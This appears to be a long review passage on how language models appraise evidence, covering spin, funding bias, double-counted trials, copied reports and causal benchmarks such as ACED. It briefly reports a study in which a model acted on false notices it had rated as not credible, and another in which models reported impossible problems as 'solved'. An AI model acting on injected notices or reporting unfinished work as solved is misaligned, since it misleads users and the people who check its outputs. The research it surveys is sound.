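RoB 2 has no question about who paid for a trial, and Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers not to add domains. Researchers have argued for years about whether the tool should cover funding.

Both sides have to explain a finding from a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the 2012 version of the review found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), but the risk of bias didn't differ between the two groups. The 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

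Lisa Bero, one of Lundh's co-authors, argued that funding should be a standard item in Cochrane's tool because it fits the definition of a bias and there is evidence linking it to more favourable results. Bero thinks opponents assume that reviewers can identify and perfectly measure every way a sponsor influences a trial. If industry trials rate as well as others on the tool but still report positive results more often, the tool may be missing some of that influence. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival. It can also draw conclusions that its data don't support, which Lundh and colleagues considered one possible explanation.

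Sterne, who later helped to develop RoB 2, disagreed in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), pointing out that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run the drug industry's trials. A more general objection is that money can change a result only through something like selective reporting, which reviewers can check directly, so a separate mark for funding would count the same fault twice. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when a product looks promising, in which case they deserve some of their extra successes.

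The ratio of 1.32 gives a rough limit on the share of positive industry reports that sponsorship could explain. Suppose 100 independent trials produce 50 positive reports and 100 comparable industry trials produce 66. Even if all 16 extra reports are undeserved, they make up only 24% of the industry's positive reports, and independent researchers would have reported the other 76% as positive too. This supports placing moderately less trust in positive reports from industry drug trials.

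The difference may be larger for other products. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 others. These numbers are small, and the sponsors may have chosen safer questions. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for reviewers of research on harmful industries, warns that the usual review methods can produce misleading conclusions if they are not adjusted, and gives sponsorship bias as an example.

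An assistant can apply the moderate discount without settling the dispute when the seller paid for the trial and the assistant can't check for missing trials or weak comparisons. If two supplements have equally sound trials but only one has independent funding, that is a fair reason to trust that one more.

### From a trial report to a sales page

RoB 2 is designed for assessors who have many documents about a trial. Its checklist of sources (Cochrane, 2019) includes journal articles, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, registry records and regulatory documents. A sales page may have only one sentence about the trial, such as "In a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, users slept 25 minutes longer."

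An assessor with only that sentence wouldn't know whether the trial concealed its assignments, so the first domain would be rated "some concerns". The sentence also doesn't say how many people finished, which would count against the trial in the third domain. A flawless trial would get the same result as the invented one with 17 missing diaries, because a poor rating would reflect how little the advertisement reported. The assistant should treat each "no information" as something to look up or ask the seller about, and give a judgement only when it has the report or has failed to get it.

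All four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to find publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the trials' registration numbers. The researchers ran the models in ordinary chat windows in early 2025, with no extra features turned on. An assistant with better search tools would probably do better, but a developer should test this.

Several habits from RoB 2 work well outside medicine. Suppose a software company randomly chose 20 of a retailer's 40 branches to get its scheduling software, and reports both lower overtime and happier managers. An assessor would judge the two results separately. Every manager knew which branches had the software, but that isn't enough to put the second domain (deviations from intended interventions) at high risk. Their knowledge matters more in the fourth domain (measurement of the outcome), because it could easily affect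 what they write in a satisfaction survey and would hardly affect overtime in the payroll records. If the company counts only the branches that "used the software as directed", it reintroduces the self-selection that randomization removed, and the assessor would object under the second domain.

The forms don't help with the rest of the purchase decision. A result with a low risk of bias may be too small to justify the price, and RoB 2 doesn't cover spin in how the seller describes it. None of these researchers asked a model for a recommendation after it had filled in the form, so none tested for a recognition–use gap between appraisal and advice.

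## Distorted abstracts and repeated trials: flaws recognised but not acted on

Two other experiments did test whether models act on the flaws they recognise, one with exaggerated trial summaries and the other with several papers from a single trial. In both, models that could identify the problem when asked often ignored it when judging the treatment.

### Thirty trials described twice

Spin is reporting that makes a trial's result look more favourable than the data support. It often appears in abstracts, which many doctors read instead of the full article. Ajdovec and colleagues cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

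Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 language models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on a primary outcome, but all the abstracts had spin. Earlier researchers had used these abstracts to test doctors, and had written a version of each without the spin and of nearly the same length. They had also replaced the treatments' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B", so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew.

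One pair of abstracts describes a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer, whose primary outcome was the time until the cancer got worse. Both versions report that the estimated rate of worsening was 8% lower with treatment A than with B, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% lower to 14% higher. The version with spin also reports that among the patients who responded, the response lasted 19.0 months with A and 10.8 with B, and concludes that A was at least as effective, with the results slightly in its favour. The other version concludes that A was not more effective, and adds that 35.4% of the patients on A had died, compared with 33.5% on B.

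After reading a short explanation of spin, the models first classified abstracts by whether they contained it. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 97%. In separate calls, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, compared with a 0.71-point increase among the cancer doctors and researchers in the earlier study. All 22 models shifted more than these experts, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ratings rose by 2.50 points.

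The ideal shift isn't necessarily zero, because the two versions sometimes report different facts. In a trial of an extra test for precancer of the cervix, the abstract with spin gives a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal smears, and only the other version gives the disappointing result for all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the test 7 from the abstract with spin and 3 from the other. Someone who never sees the overall result might reasonably be a little more hopeful, but the human experts had the same incomplete abstracts and were much less impressed. They also rated the trials as slightly less rigorous when the abstract had spin, so some of them may have held the spin against the researchers.

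Assistants summarise studies more often than they score them, so Yun and colleagues asked the models to rewrite each abstract for a fifth-grader, then had three models rate the treatments from these summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were 2.47 points higher when the original abstract had spin, almost the same shift as when it rated from the abstracts themselves. In one summary, of a childhood leukaemia trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that the treatment hardly changed survival, then added that girls who got it did better than boys. No people rated the summaries, so it isn't clear how much they would mislead a patient.

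### Warning the model

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the effect. In two of them, they told the model in the prompt whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct answer or the model's own earlier answer. In the third, the model judged whether the abstract contained spin and then rated the treatment in the same reply. In all three, they also told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin.

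| Extra rating points due to spin | Average of 22 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.38 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Model's own earlier answer | 2.59 | 1.63 | 1.93 |
| Correct answer | 1.94 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Checks for spin, then rates | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Checking and rating in one reply brought the better models close to the human experts' 0.71, but this advantage may not generalise. Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. In these tests, supplying the correct answer worked best, reducing the average shift from 1.99 points to 1.05, while supplying the models' own answers made no difference.

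Because all 30 cancer trials had failed on their primary outcomes, the experiment can't show whether the warnings would make a model underrate a treatment that works. AlpaCare 7B, a small medical model, showed some sign of overcorrection. After checking for spin, it rated treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract contained spin than when it didn't.

These models are also old. The best date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the rating experiment with current ones. In the closest newer work, *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcomes. The best, o1, was itself released in December 2024. It judged 97% of the trials correctly from the title and abstract, and 92% from the conclusions alone. It mistook ten failed trials for successes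 when it had only the conclusions, but judged them correctly from the whole abstract. Six of those ten conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome.

A model can correctly identify whether a trial met its primary outcome but still be too optimistic about the treatment. GPT-4o did this correctly for 93% of Koechli and colleagues' trials from the title and abstract, but in the earlier experiment spin raised its benefit ratings by 3.13 points. The two experiments used different trials and slightly different versions of GPT-4o. Even so, it seems unlikely that GPT-4o was misled mainly because it couldn't tell which trials had failed.

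### Two papers from one migraine trial

A large trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report, a safety analysis and a five-year follow-up. A seller can list them all, and a careless reader will count each as a separate study. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this mistake.

One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraines. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE, which supports the claim that erenumab makes migraines less frequent. A later paper analysing the STRIVE data also supports the claim, as does a paper on a separate trial called ARISE.

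In the recognition task, the model saw both additional papers and had to pick the one that added independent evidence. GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten calls, five with the papers in each order. In the aggregation task, it saw the main report with only one of the additional papers, judged how well the two together supported the claim, and marked whether the added paper was independent corroboration. When the added paper was the later STRIVE analysis, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent in all five calls. It did the same in two other cases, on an asthma drug and a kidney drug, where it had also picked the independent trial in all ten recognition calls.

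Across nine cases, Krishna and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 either exact repeats of the evidence or nothing new. It handled these correctly in all 45 calls, so it was not simply counting documents.

The mistake can matter a lot to a buyer. In the earlier Bayes calculation, one positive trial put the probability that a product works at 0.80. A second positive, independent trial of the same quality would raise it to 0.98. An assistant that mistakes a second paper on the first trial for a new trial would also reach 0.98, when the probability should still be about 0.80.

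Krishna and colleagues then told the models to group the papers by trial before judging them, and supplied the trials' identifiers. They tested this on two new cases, on early HIV treatment and lung cancer. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the same-trial paper in four calls out of five in each case. With the instruction, it never made this error and still credited the independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, made the error in every call, with or without the instruction.

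Only five of the 14 clinical cases isolate this question, and repeated calls on one case show only how consistent a model is on that case. GPT-5.5 made the error in all five. A model that made the error in only 55% of such cases would still make it in all five of a random sample about one time in 20. Krishna and colleagues chose their cases deliberately, so the true rate is even less certain. They also measured an entry in a form rather than a recommendation, and a model might fill in that field wrongly and still give sensible advice about erenumab.

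### When repetition outweighs the source

Sellers' claims also spread through press releases, news sites and reviews that copy one another. Each copy adds little or no evidence, but a model may treat it as confirmation. If an assistant read six articles about the survey of sleep capsule buyers and counted them as six surveys, it would put the probability that the capsules work at 0.43 instead of 0.23, which is just high enough for it to recommend them.

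*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 freely available models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. When each fact appeared once, most models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users. But when one social media user's version appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's.

The repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of sources. When two social media users supported a claim but their shared version appeared only once, the models still sided with the government. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with repetition as it had given without it. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training removed up to 79.2% of the effect of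 repetition. All of these models had to answer without reasoning first, so an assistant that reasons might do better.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reports from different outlets. They then added a note that the three reports were reprints of one story.

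| False claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The small models ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it but discounted the copied reports too heavily. Three copies of a report are worth as much as one, so it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, but it accepted none. It couldn't tell true claims about invented people from false ones and accepted both at nearly the same rates, so the note made it reject true claims as well. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", the overreaction was much smaller: it answered "unsure" for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report.

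Even a model that follows such an instruction perfectly can give a worse answer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. In one version, the errors in a source's three reports were independent. Three such reports that agree raise a probability of 50% to 86%, whereas one report raises it only to 65%.

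Shao and colleagues told the models to count only one report from each source. Both models did so in all 744 test cases, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Without the instruction, their answers had been almost exactly right. Counting each source once is correct for reprints and nearly correct for two papers on the same outcome in the same patients. It is wrong for five separate trials from one seller, because they share a sponsor but not participants or chance errors.

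### Why a model might not use what it knows

The simplest explanation for the recognition–use gap is that nothing in the second task prompts the model to check for the flaw. Krishna and colleagues' prompts support this. Their recognition prompt defines independent evidence and excludes later analyses of the same trial. Their aggregation prompt doesn't define it, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent" to mean a different paper. The aggregation prompt does explain how to label evidence that is out of scope or conflicts with the claim, and GPT-5.5 handled both correctly in all 30 calls that tested them. When Krishna and colleagues added the same-trial rule in the kidney drug case, GPT-5.5's errors fell from five out of five to none.

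The gap may also come from testing the two abilities in separate calls. A new call includes no record of the criticism the model made in the last one, so its answer doesn't contradict anything in its context. Even if this explains the gap, it is still a problem for buyers, who will rarely ask for a critique first.

Separate calls also can't explain contradictions within a single answer. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer didn't take it into account. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a milder version of this contradiction in three newer models, which failed to reject an impossible mechanics problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported the original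 as "solved". Solving the corrected problem may have been helpful, but a program that read only the final status would have treated the impossible problem as solved.

A model may also tend to adopt whatever answer it is given, especially a fluent and confident one. The spin results fit this explanation, because a correct warning still left an average shift of 1.94 points. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a much stronger effect without any persuasive writing. They gave twelve models logic puzzles along with wrong solutions. When asked to check a solution, and allowed to show their working, eleven models rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. When asked to solve the puzzle with the same wrong solution in view, all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time.

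This was probably due in part to the models doing too little working. In related science problems, ten of the twelve models typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens (word fragments) they were allowed for working. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted 45% of the wrong answers when its working was short but 21% when it was long. But Kawada and Kellis found a signal inside a Llama model that showed whether an answer had passed its check, and changing this signal hardly affected the model's answer. A similar change in a Gemma model did affect the answer. The gap between recognising a flaw and acting on it may therefore have different causes in different models.

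*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) offers weaker support for the idea that models fail to use what they know. A simple statistical method could partly recover the strength of the evidence for a medical claim from the internal activity of 22 models, but when asked to grade that evidence, the models did no better than chance. The signal came largely from the claims' wording and didn't carry over to new topics, so it may not amount to knowledge of the evidence.

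One experiment could separate the main explanations for why models recognise a flaw but don't act on it. Researchers would take a trial report with fixed numbers and independently vary three things: whether its last sentence is promotional or neutral, whether the prompt asks for a check, and whether the model's own earlier critique appears in the conversation. If the models only need prompting, a request to check should remove the promotional sentence's effect. If the problem is that the critique and the rating happen in separate calls, including the earlier critique should remove the effect without a request. If a fluent conclusion outweighs the flaws a model has recognised, the promotional sentence should still raise the rating after a correct critique.

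Yun and colleagues' results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest a mixture. Giving the model its own earlier answer about spin reduced the shift by about a third, and having it check for spin in the same reply reduced it by about two-thirds. But they also asked for scepticism in their prompts, and the abstracts differed in facts as well as wording, so these figures aren't conclusive.

### Why a quiz about flaws isn't enough

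Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected spin almost perfectly, but spin shifted its benefit ratings more than three times as much as it shifted the human experts'. A developer who tested only detection would not have learned whether spin would affect the model's advice.

Newer models show a similar gap between recognition and judgement on other tasks. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked models to judge claims from mixed evidence and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose one side in 44 cases, but in 29 of them it recognised, when asked, that there was substantial evidence on both sides. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised this in 28 of the 45 cases where it wrongly chose one side.

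The gap can extend to actions. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models rated the credibility of false notices, then received a user's request and simulated tools. Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 48% of the logistics notices, although it had rated their credibility very low. It refused every notice that asked for passwords or payments, so it did act on its doubts when the danger was more obvious.

Training a model to find more flaws could also make it reject sound evidence. Yang and Wang reworded their task for four models, offering "flawed" as an answer and asking them to explain any defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

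## Causal reasoning tests with a hidden true answer: ACED

Human reviewers often disagree about how biased a trial is, so when a model disagrees with them, it can be hard to tell who is wrong. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher writes the equations behind the data and can calculate what would have happened under any other choice. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test how well language models gather causal evidence and act on it. The benchmark has two suites. The model answers set questions in ACED-QUERY and diagnoses a failing system in ACED-REPAIR.

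### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

Each ACED-REPAIR task starts with a written report on a production system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a clinical ward, whose output has dropped. The report lists about 25 controls the agent can change and 26 signals it can measure. A hidden causal model, a set of equations linking all of these, determines what happens when the agent changes a control.

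At each turn the agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, analyse its data with code, or give its answer. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, well below the best setting of 25.6. This leaves the plants short of micronutrients and eventually damages the leaves. The agent can measure the dead leaf tissue but not the shortage that causes it. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also rise and fall with yield, but only because a hidden difference between planting groups affects them all. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls reduce yield above a certain dose. Setting irrigation to 25.6 pulses raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week.

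The agent recommends a fix, and Chen and colleagues run it through the hidden model. They score its effect on a true objective. The agent sees only a reported outcome, which usually tracks that objective.

benefit = (result with the agent's fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change)

A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. If the average results were 690 and 1,040, a fix that raised yield from 690 to 900 would score 210/350 = 0.6 and fail. To be accepted, the agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction each effective control works in.

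### Good at questions, poor at repairs

The easier questions in ACED-QUERY name the comparison, such as whether one variable affects another. The agent can request observational or experimental data, but it doesn't have to work out what to investigate. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly in at least one of the set-ups that Chen and colleagues tried, whereas models that guessed without data got about half right. On harder tasks, such as choosing an action that helps without harming a protected group, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 94%.

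Repairs were much harder. Chen and colleagues accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4%, and some scored 0%. Yet Gemini had reached 90% on the harder ACED-QUERY tasks, where GPT-6 Astra reached at most 77%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that answers well-posed causal questions well will also investigate well.

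The scores also vary by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same 54 worlds.

### Five structures that resemble sales evidence

Each ACED-REPAIR world has one of nine causal structures, five of which resemble problems in vendor evidence. The table gives the share of worlds in which each model's fix worked, whether or not the model could explain the fault.

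| Structure | What misleads | What a working fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that merely correlates with the outcome looks like its cause | Change the setting further up the chain | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | A filter has removed part of the observational record | Compare experiments, not the filtered record | 58% | 56% | 50% |
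| Reversed correlation | The correlation points the wrong way | Move the control against the correlation | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Misleading surrogate | One control changes the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignore that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Hidden subgroup | A treatment helps some units and harms others | Treat only the right group, and also fix a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The Claude scores come from 60 worlds per structure. The GPT scores come from only six worlds, each run three times, so one extra success adds almost 6 percentage points to a GPT score.

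The survey of sleep capsule buyers is a confounded comparison. Selection occurs when a software company publishes case studies only of customers who stayed. If bad sleepers buy more capsules, the correlation can reverse, and capsules that help might look harmful.

The surrogate result is encouraging but may overstate how well these models resist surrogates. An agent that recommended a control that changes only the reading would still pass if it also recommended the real fix, because the extra control doesn't affect the true objective. A buyer, however, would waste money on a product that improves only a wristband reading.

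The very low scores on hidden subgroups are also hard to interpret, because these worlds require a second fix. In three worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the correct policy for the subgroups but left out the other fix. The same three models fixed at most 6% of the worlds that had two independent causes and no subgroups, so much of the difficulty probably comes from having to fix two things. The subgroup differences in ACED are also real, so an agent that believed every subgroup result would do no worse on these worlds, although Prevagen's subgroup results would have misled it.

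### Where the investigations stop

Chen and colleagues used the hidden model to grade every experiment as if it were a final answer, which let them see how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of worlds in which the agent reached each stage in its first run.

| Model | Tested an effective control on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
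|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT models usually found an effective control, but their failed answers often lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, because it either didn't test an effective control on its own or tested it only in the wrong direction.

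Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so the recognition–use gap hardly appears at this stage. This may be because the agent plainly sees the output recover when it changes a setting, and there is no sales text promoting something else. The gap is easier to see in ACED-QUERY, where 35% of failed attempts with no turn limit included adequate evidence for the right answer at some point. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with a human annotator on 85% of a sample.

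A simple script did better than most of the models at repairs. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose. It fixed 52.8% of all 540 worlds, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the models relied on their own notes from turn to turn. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full history on the smaller set of 54 worlds, its fix rate rose from 39% to 52%. Still, the script shows that an agent can start from naive correlations and do fairly well, as long as it can test them.

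In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the interpretation of evidence separately from its collection by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made experimental data and asking which variables directly affected an outcome. When the experiments changed one variable and held the others fixed, the model identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 simulated systems. When the other variables were free to respond, it identified them in only 9 of 15. This second kind of experiment measured total effects, which include indirect ones. For instance, a capsule that improves sleep only by getting people to bed earlier has a total effect on sleep but no direct effect.

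The data were accurate in both cases, and the model could have run more experiments. Fifteen systems is a small sample, but vendor evidence, too, often accurately measures something slightly different from what the reader wants to know. Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5% of errors across 13 models to drawing conclusions before collecting enough evidence.

### Tests that only ask questions

Most earlier tests of causal reasoning supplied all the necessary information in text. CLadder (2023) was a set of yes-or-no questions about small causal models, with the necessary probabilities included, and GPT-4 answered 62% of them correctly. Corr2Cause (2024) tested whether language models could infer causes from correlations alone, and they did little better than chance.

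The more recent *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about 4,145 short passages. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got about 93% right when asked what caused an event, 82% when asked what a new action would do, and 72% to 73% when asked what would have happened if the past had been different. But the questions assume that the passages are true. One medical passage states that a blocked artery caused a patient's heart trouble, and the correct answer simply repeats that statement. A model that also took a brochure as true would repeat the seller's claim.

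In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of patients, recording who took a treatment and who recovered. In every list, treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. Models read the lists and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers counted any rating above 0 as a sign of a causal illusion.

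| Model (all from 2024) | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Zero is too strict a standard for the models' answers. In one example, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, and so did 3 of 6 untreated ones. With so few untreated patients, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates runs from about −44 to +44 percentage points, so the treatment could be very helpful or very harmful. The models had to reply with a number alone, so they couldn't answer "I can't tell" or show their reasoning.

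An average of 75.7 is still much too high, since the scale defined 50 as "quite effective". Knowledge of real medicines can't explain it, because the models rated invented treatments at least as highly. But none of the lists showed a treatment that worked, so we can't tell whether a model would have given 75 to everything or a higher score, such as 95, to effective treatments. Those would be quite different faults. The experiment is also worth repeating on current models that can reason before they answer.

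In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) tested whether models match the wording of a question instead of working out its causal structure. They wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon season will increase both (yes). They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other.

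| Llama-3.2-3B | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Trained on answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained on reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Same, with the steps gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model seems to have learned very little of any kind from answer-only training, since it scored about the same afterwards as before. Wang and colleagues take its low scores as a sign that it relied on wording, but a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would have got nearly every test question wrong.

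The improvement from reasoning steps is large, but it may depend partly on the model learning a formula. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant sentences before the steps, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full steps and 9 points for the model whose steps they had gradually removed.

### Reasoning or recall?

Researchers disagree about what a high score on such tests means. Zečević and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training data without reasoning about causes. A model can correctly state that smoking causes cancer without being able to work out whether a new supplement improves sleep.

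There is good evidence that models have memorized some of the standard examples. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 could reproduce every link in three small textbook diagrams, given only each diagram's name and variables. A method relying on a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on one of these diagrams but 0.54 on a newer one about Alzheimer's disease. The newer diagram may also be harder, since the five experts behind it disagreed substantially.

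*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced meaningful names with placeholders such as X1. The accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CLadder's questions about interventions, and by about 30 on CRASS, a set of everyday what-if questions. Part of this fall is unrelated to recall, because everyday questions are hard to answer without knowing what the objects are, and some of the CLadder questions became garbled. One still gave probabilities for people who "drink coffee" but asked about the effect of "X2 coffee". Most of the models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, lost 3.2 points on CLadder and 15.7 on CRASS.

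*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic weakness in CLadder. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on it, but a simple statistical classifier that used only superficial features of the questions scored 87%. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causal structure, which is needed to calculate the answer properly, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with a similar design.

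A model can answer many of CLadder's questions about average effects correctly just by comparing the first two percentages in the text. The sleep company made the same kind of comparison between its buyers and non-buyers. A model could therefore get an excellent score for causal reasoning by making the mistake that an assistant needs to catch.

By contrast, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, found that most of the more than 20 models they tested followed the stated causal rules more consistently than 48 students did on problems where two causes can produce the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements hardly changed when random strings replaced the names, which suggests it wasn't relying on remembered facts.

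Dettki and colleagues also found a tendency that could matter for sales claims. Most models gave less weight than the students to causes that the text didn't mention. The formula they fitted to the answers shows why this matters. For a single cause that is present, it becomes:

chance of the effect = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)

Here b is the chance that unmentioned causes produce the effect, and m is the strength of the stated cause. Suppose 60% of capsule users sleep better after a month. If half of all users would have improved without the capsules, b is 0.5 and m is 0.2. A reader who assumes that nothing else improves sleep sets b to 0 and gets an m of 0.6, three times as high. The models may have taken the problems as self-contained exercises, though, since the instructions didn't say whether to consider other causes.

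ACED removes much of the doubt about whether a model is recalling answers. In ACED-REPAIR, the names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles at random. Irrigation is at fault in one greenhouse and may do nothing in the next, so knowing about plants doesn't identify the right control. In ACED-QUERY, they tested whether a model could guess the answers from the names. Without data, Claude Opus 5.5 got 45.3% right with real names and 44.4% with placeholders.

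A model that reliably repairs these worlds must therefore be learning from the data. It may not be reasoning about causes in any deep sense, because the correlation-ranking script repairs about half of the worlds with a fixed routine. A routine that reliably finds the truth would be good enough for a buyer.

Random roles also make background knowledge useless, or even harmful if an agent wastes experiments on the most plausible control. But a shopping assistant should use what it knows, for example by trusting a trial that measured blood pressure more than one that measured a little-known enzyme. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

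### What to ask for when you can't experiment

An assistant reading a brochure faces a different task from an agent in CLadder or ACED. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies all the information needed, so it can't test whether a model recognises when the available evidence doesn't justify a causal conclusion. In ACED, the agent can collect missing information by changing the system. An assistant usually can't run its own trial, such as giving 400 people a capsule. It has the evidence the seller chose to print, and it can search for more or ask.

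Choosing what to ask for is then the most important skill. An agent in a selection world can run an experiment to get unfiltered data, but an assistant has to ask the seller what happened to the customers who left. The seller may not know or may not reply, and the assistant still has to advise the user.

A researcher could adapt ACED to test how well an assistant appraises a seller's evidence. The test would keep the hidden model and add a simulated seller, which would present some of its data in a brochure and keep the rest in files. The assistant could request perhaps three files before recommending for or against the product, and the researcher would then calculate how the purchase affected the user. In some test cases, the brochure should be right, and the best assistant would recommend the product without using all its requests.

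## Shopping and tool-choosing agents reading seller-written text

Sellers write much of what a shopping assistant reads. Several researchers have tested how much ordinary sales language changes which product or tool an AI agent picks. These experiments record a choice, whereas most of the tests of medical appraisal recorded only a judgement or a rating. Few of the shopping and tool-choice experiments involve anything like a clinical trial.

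### Two listings that differ by a phrase

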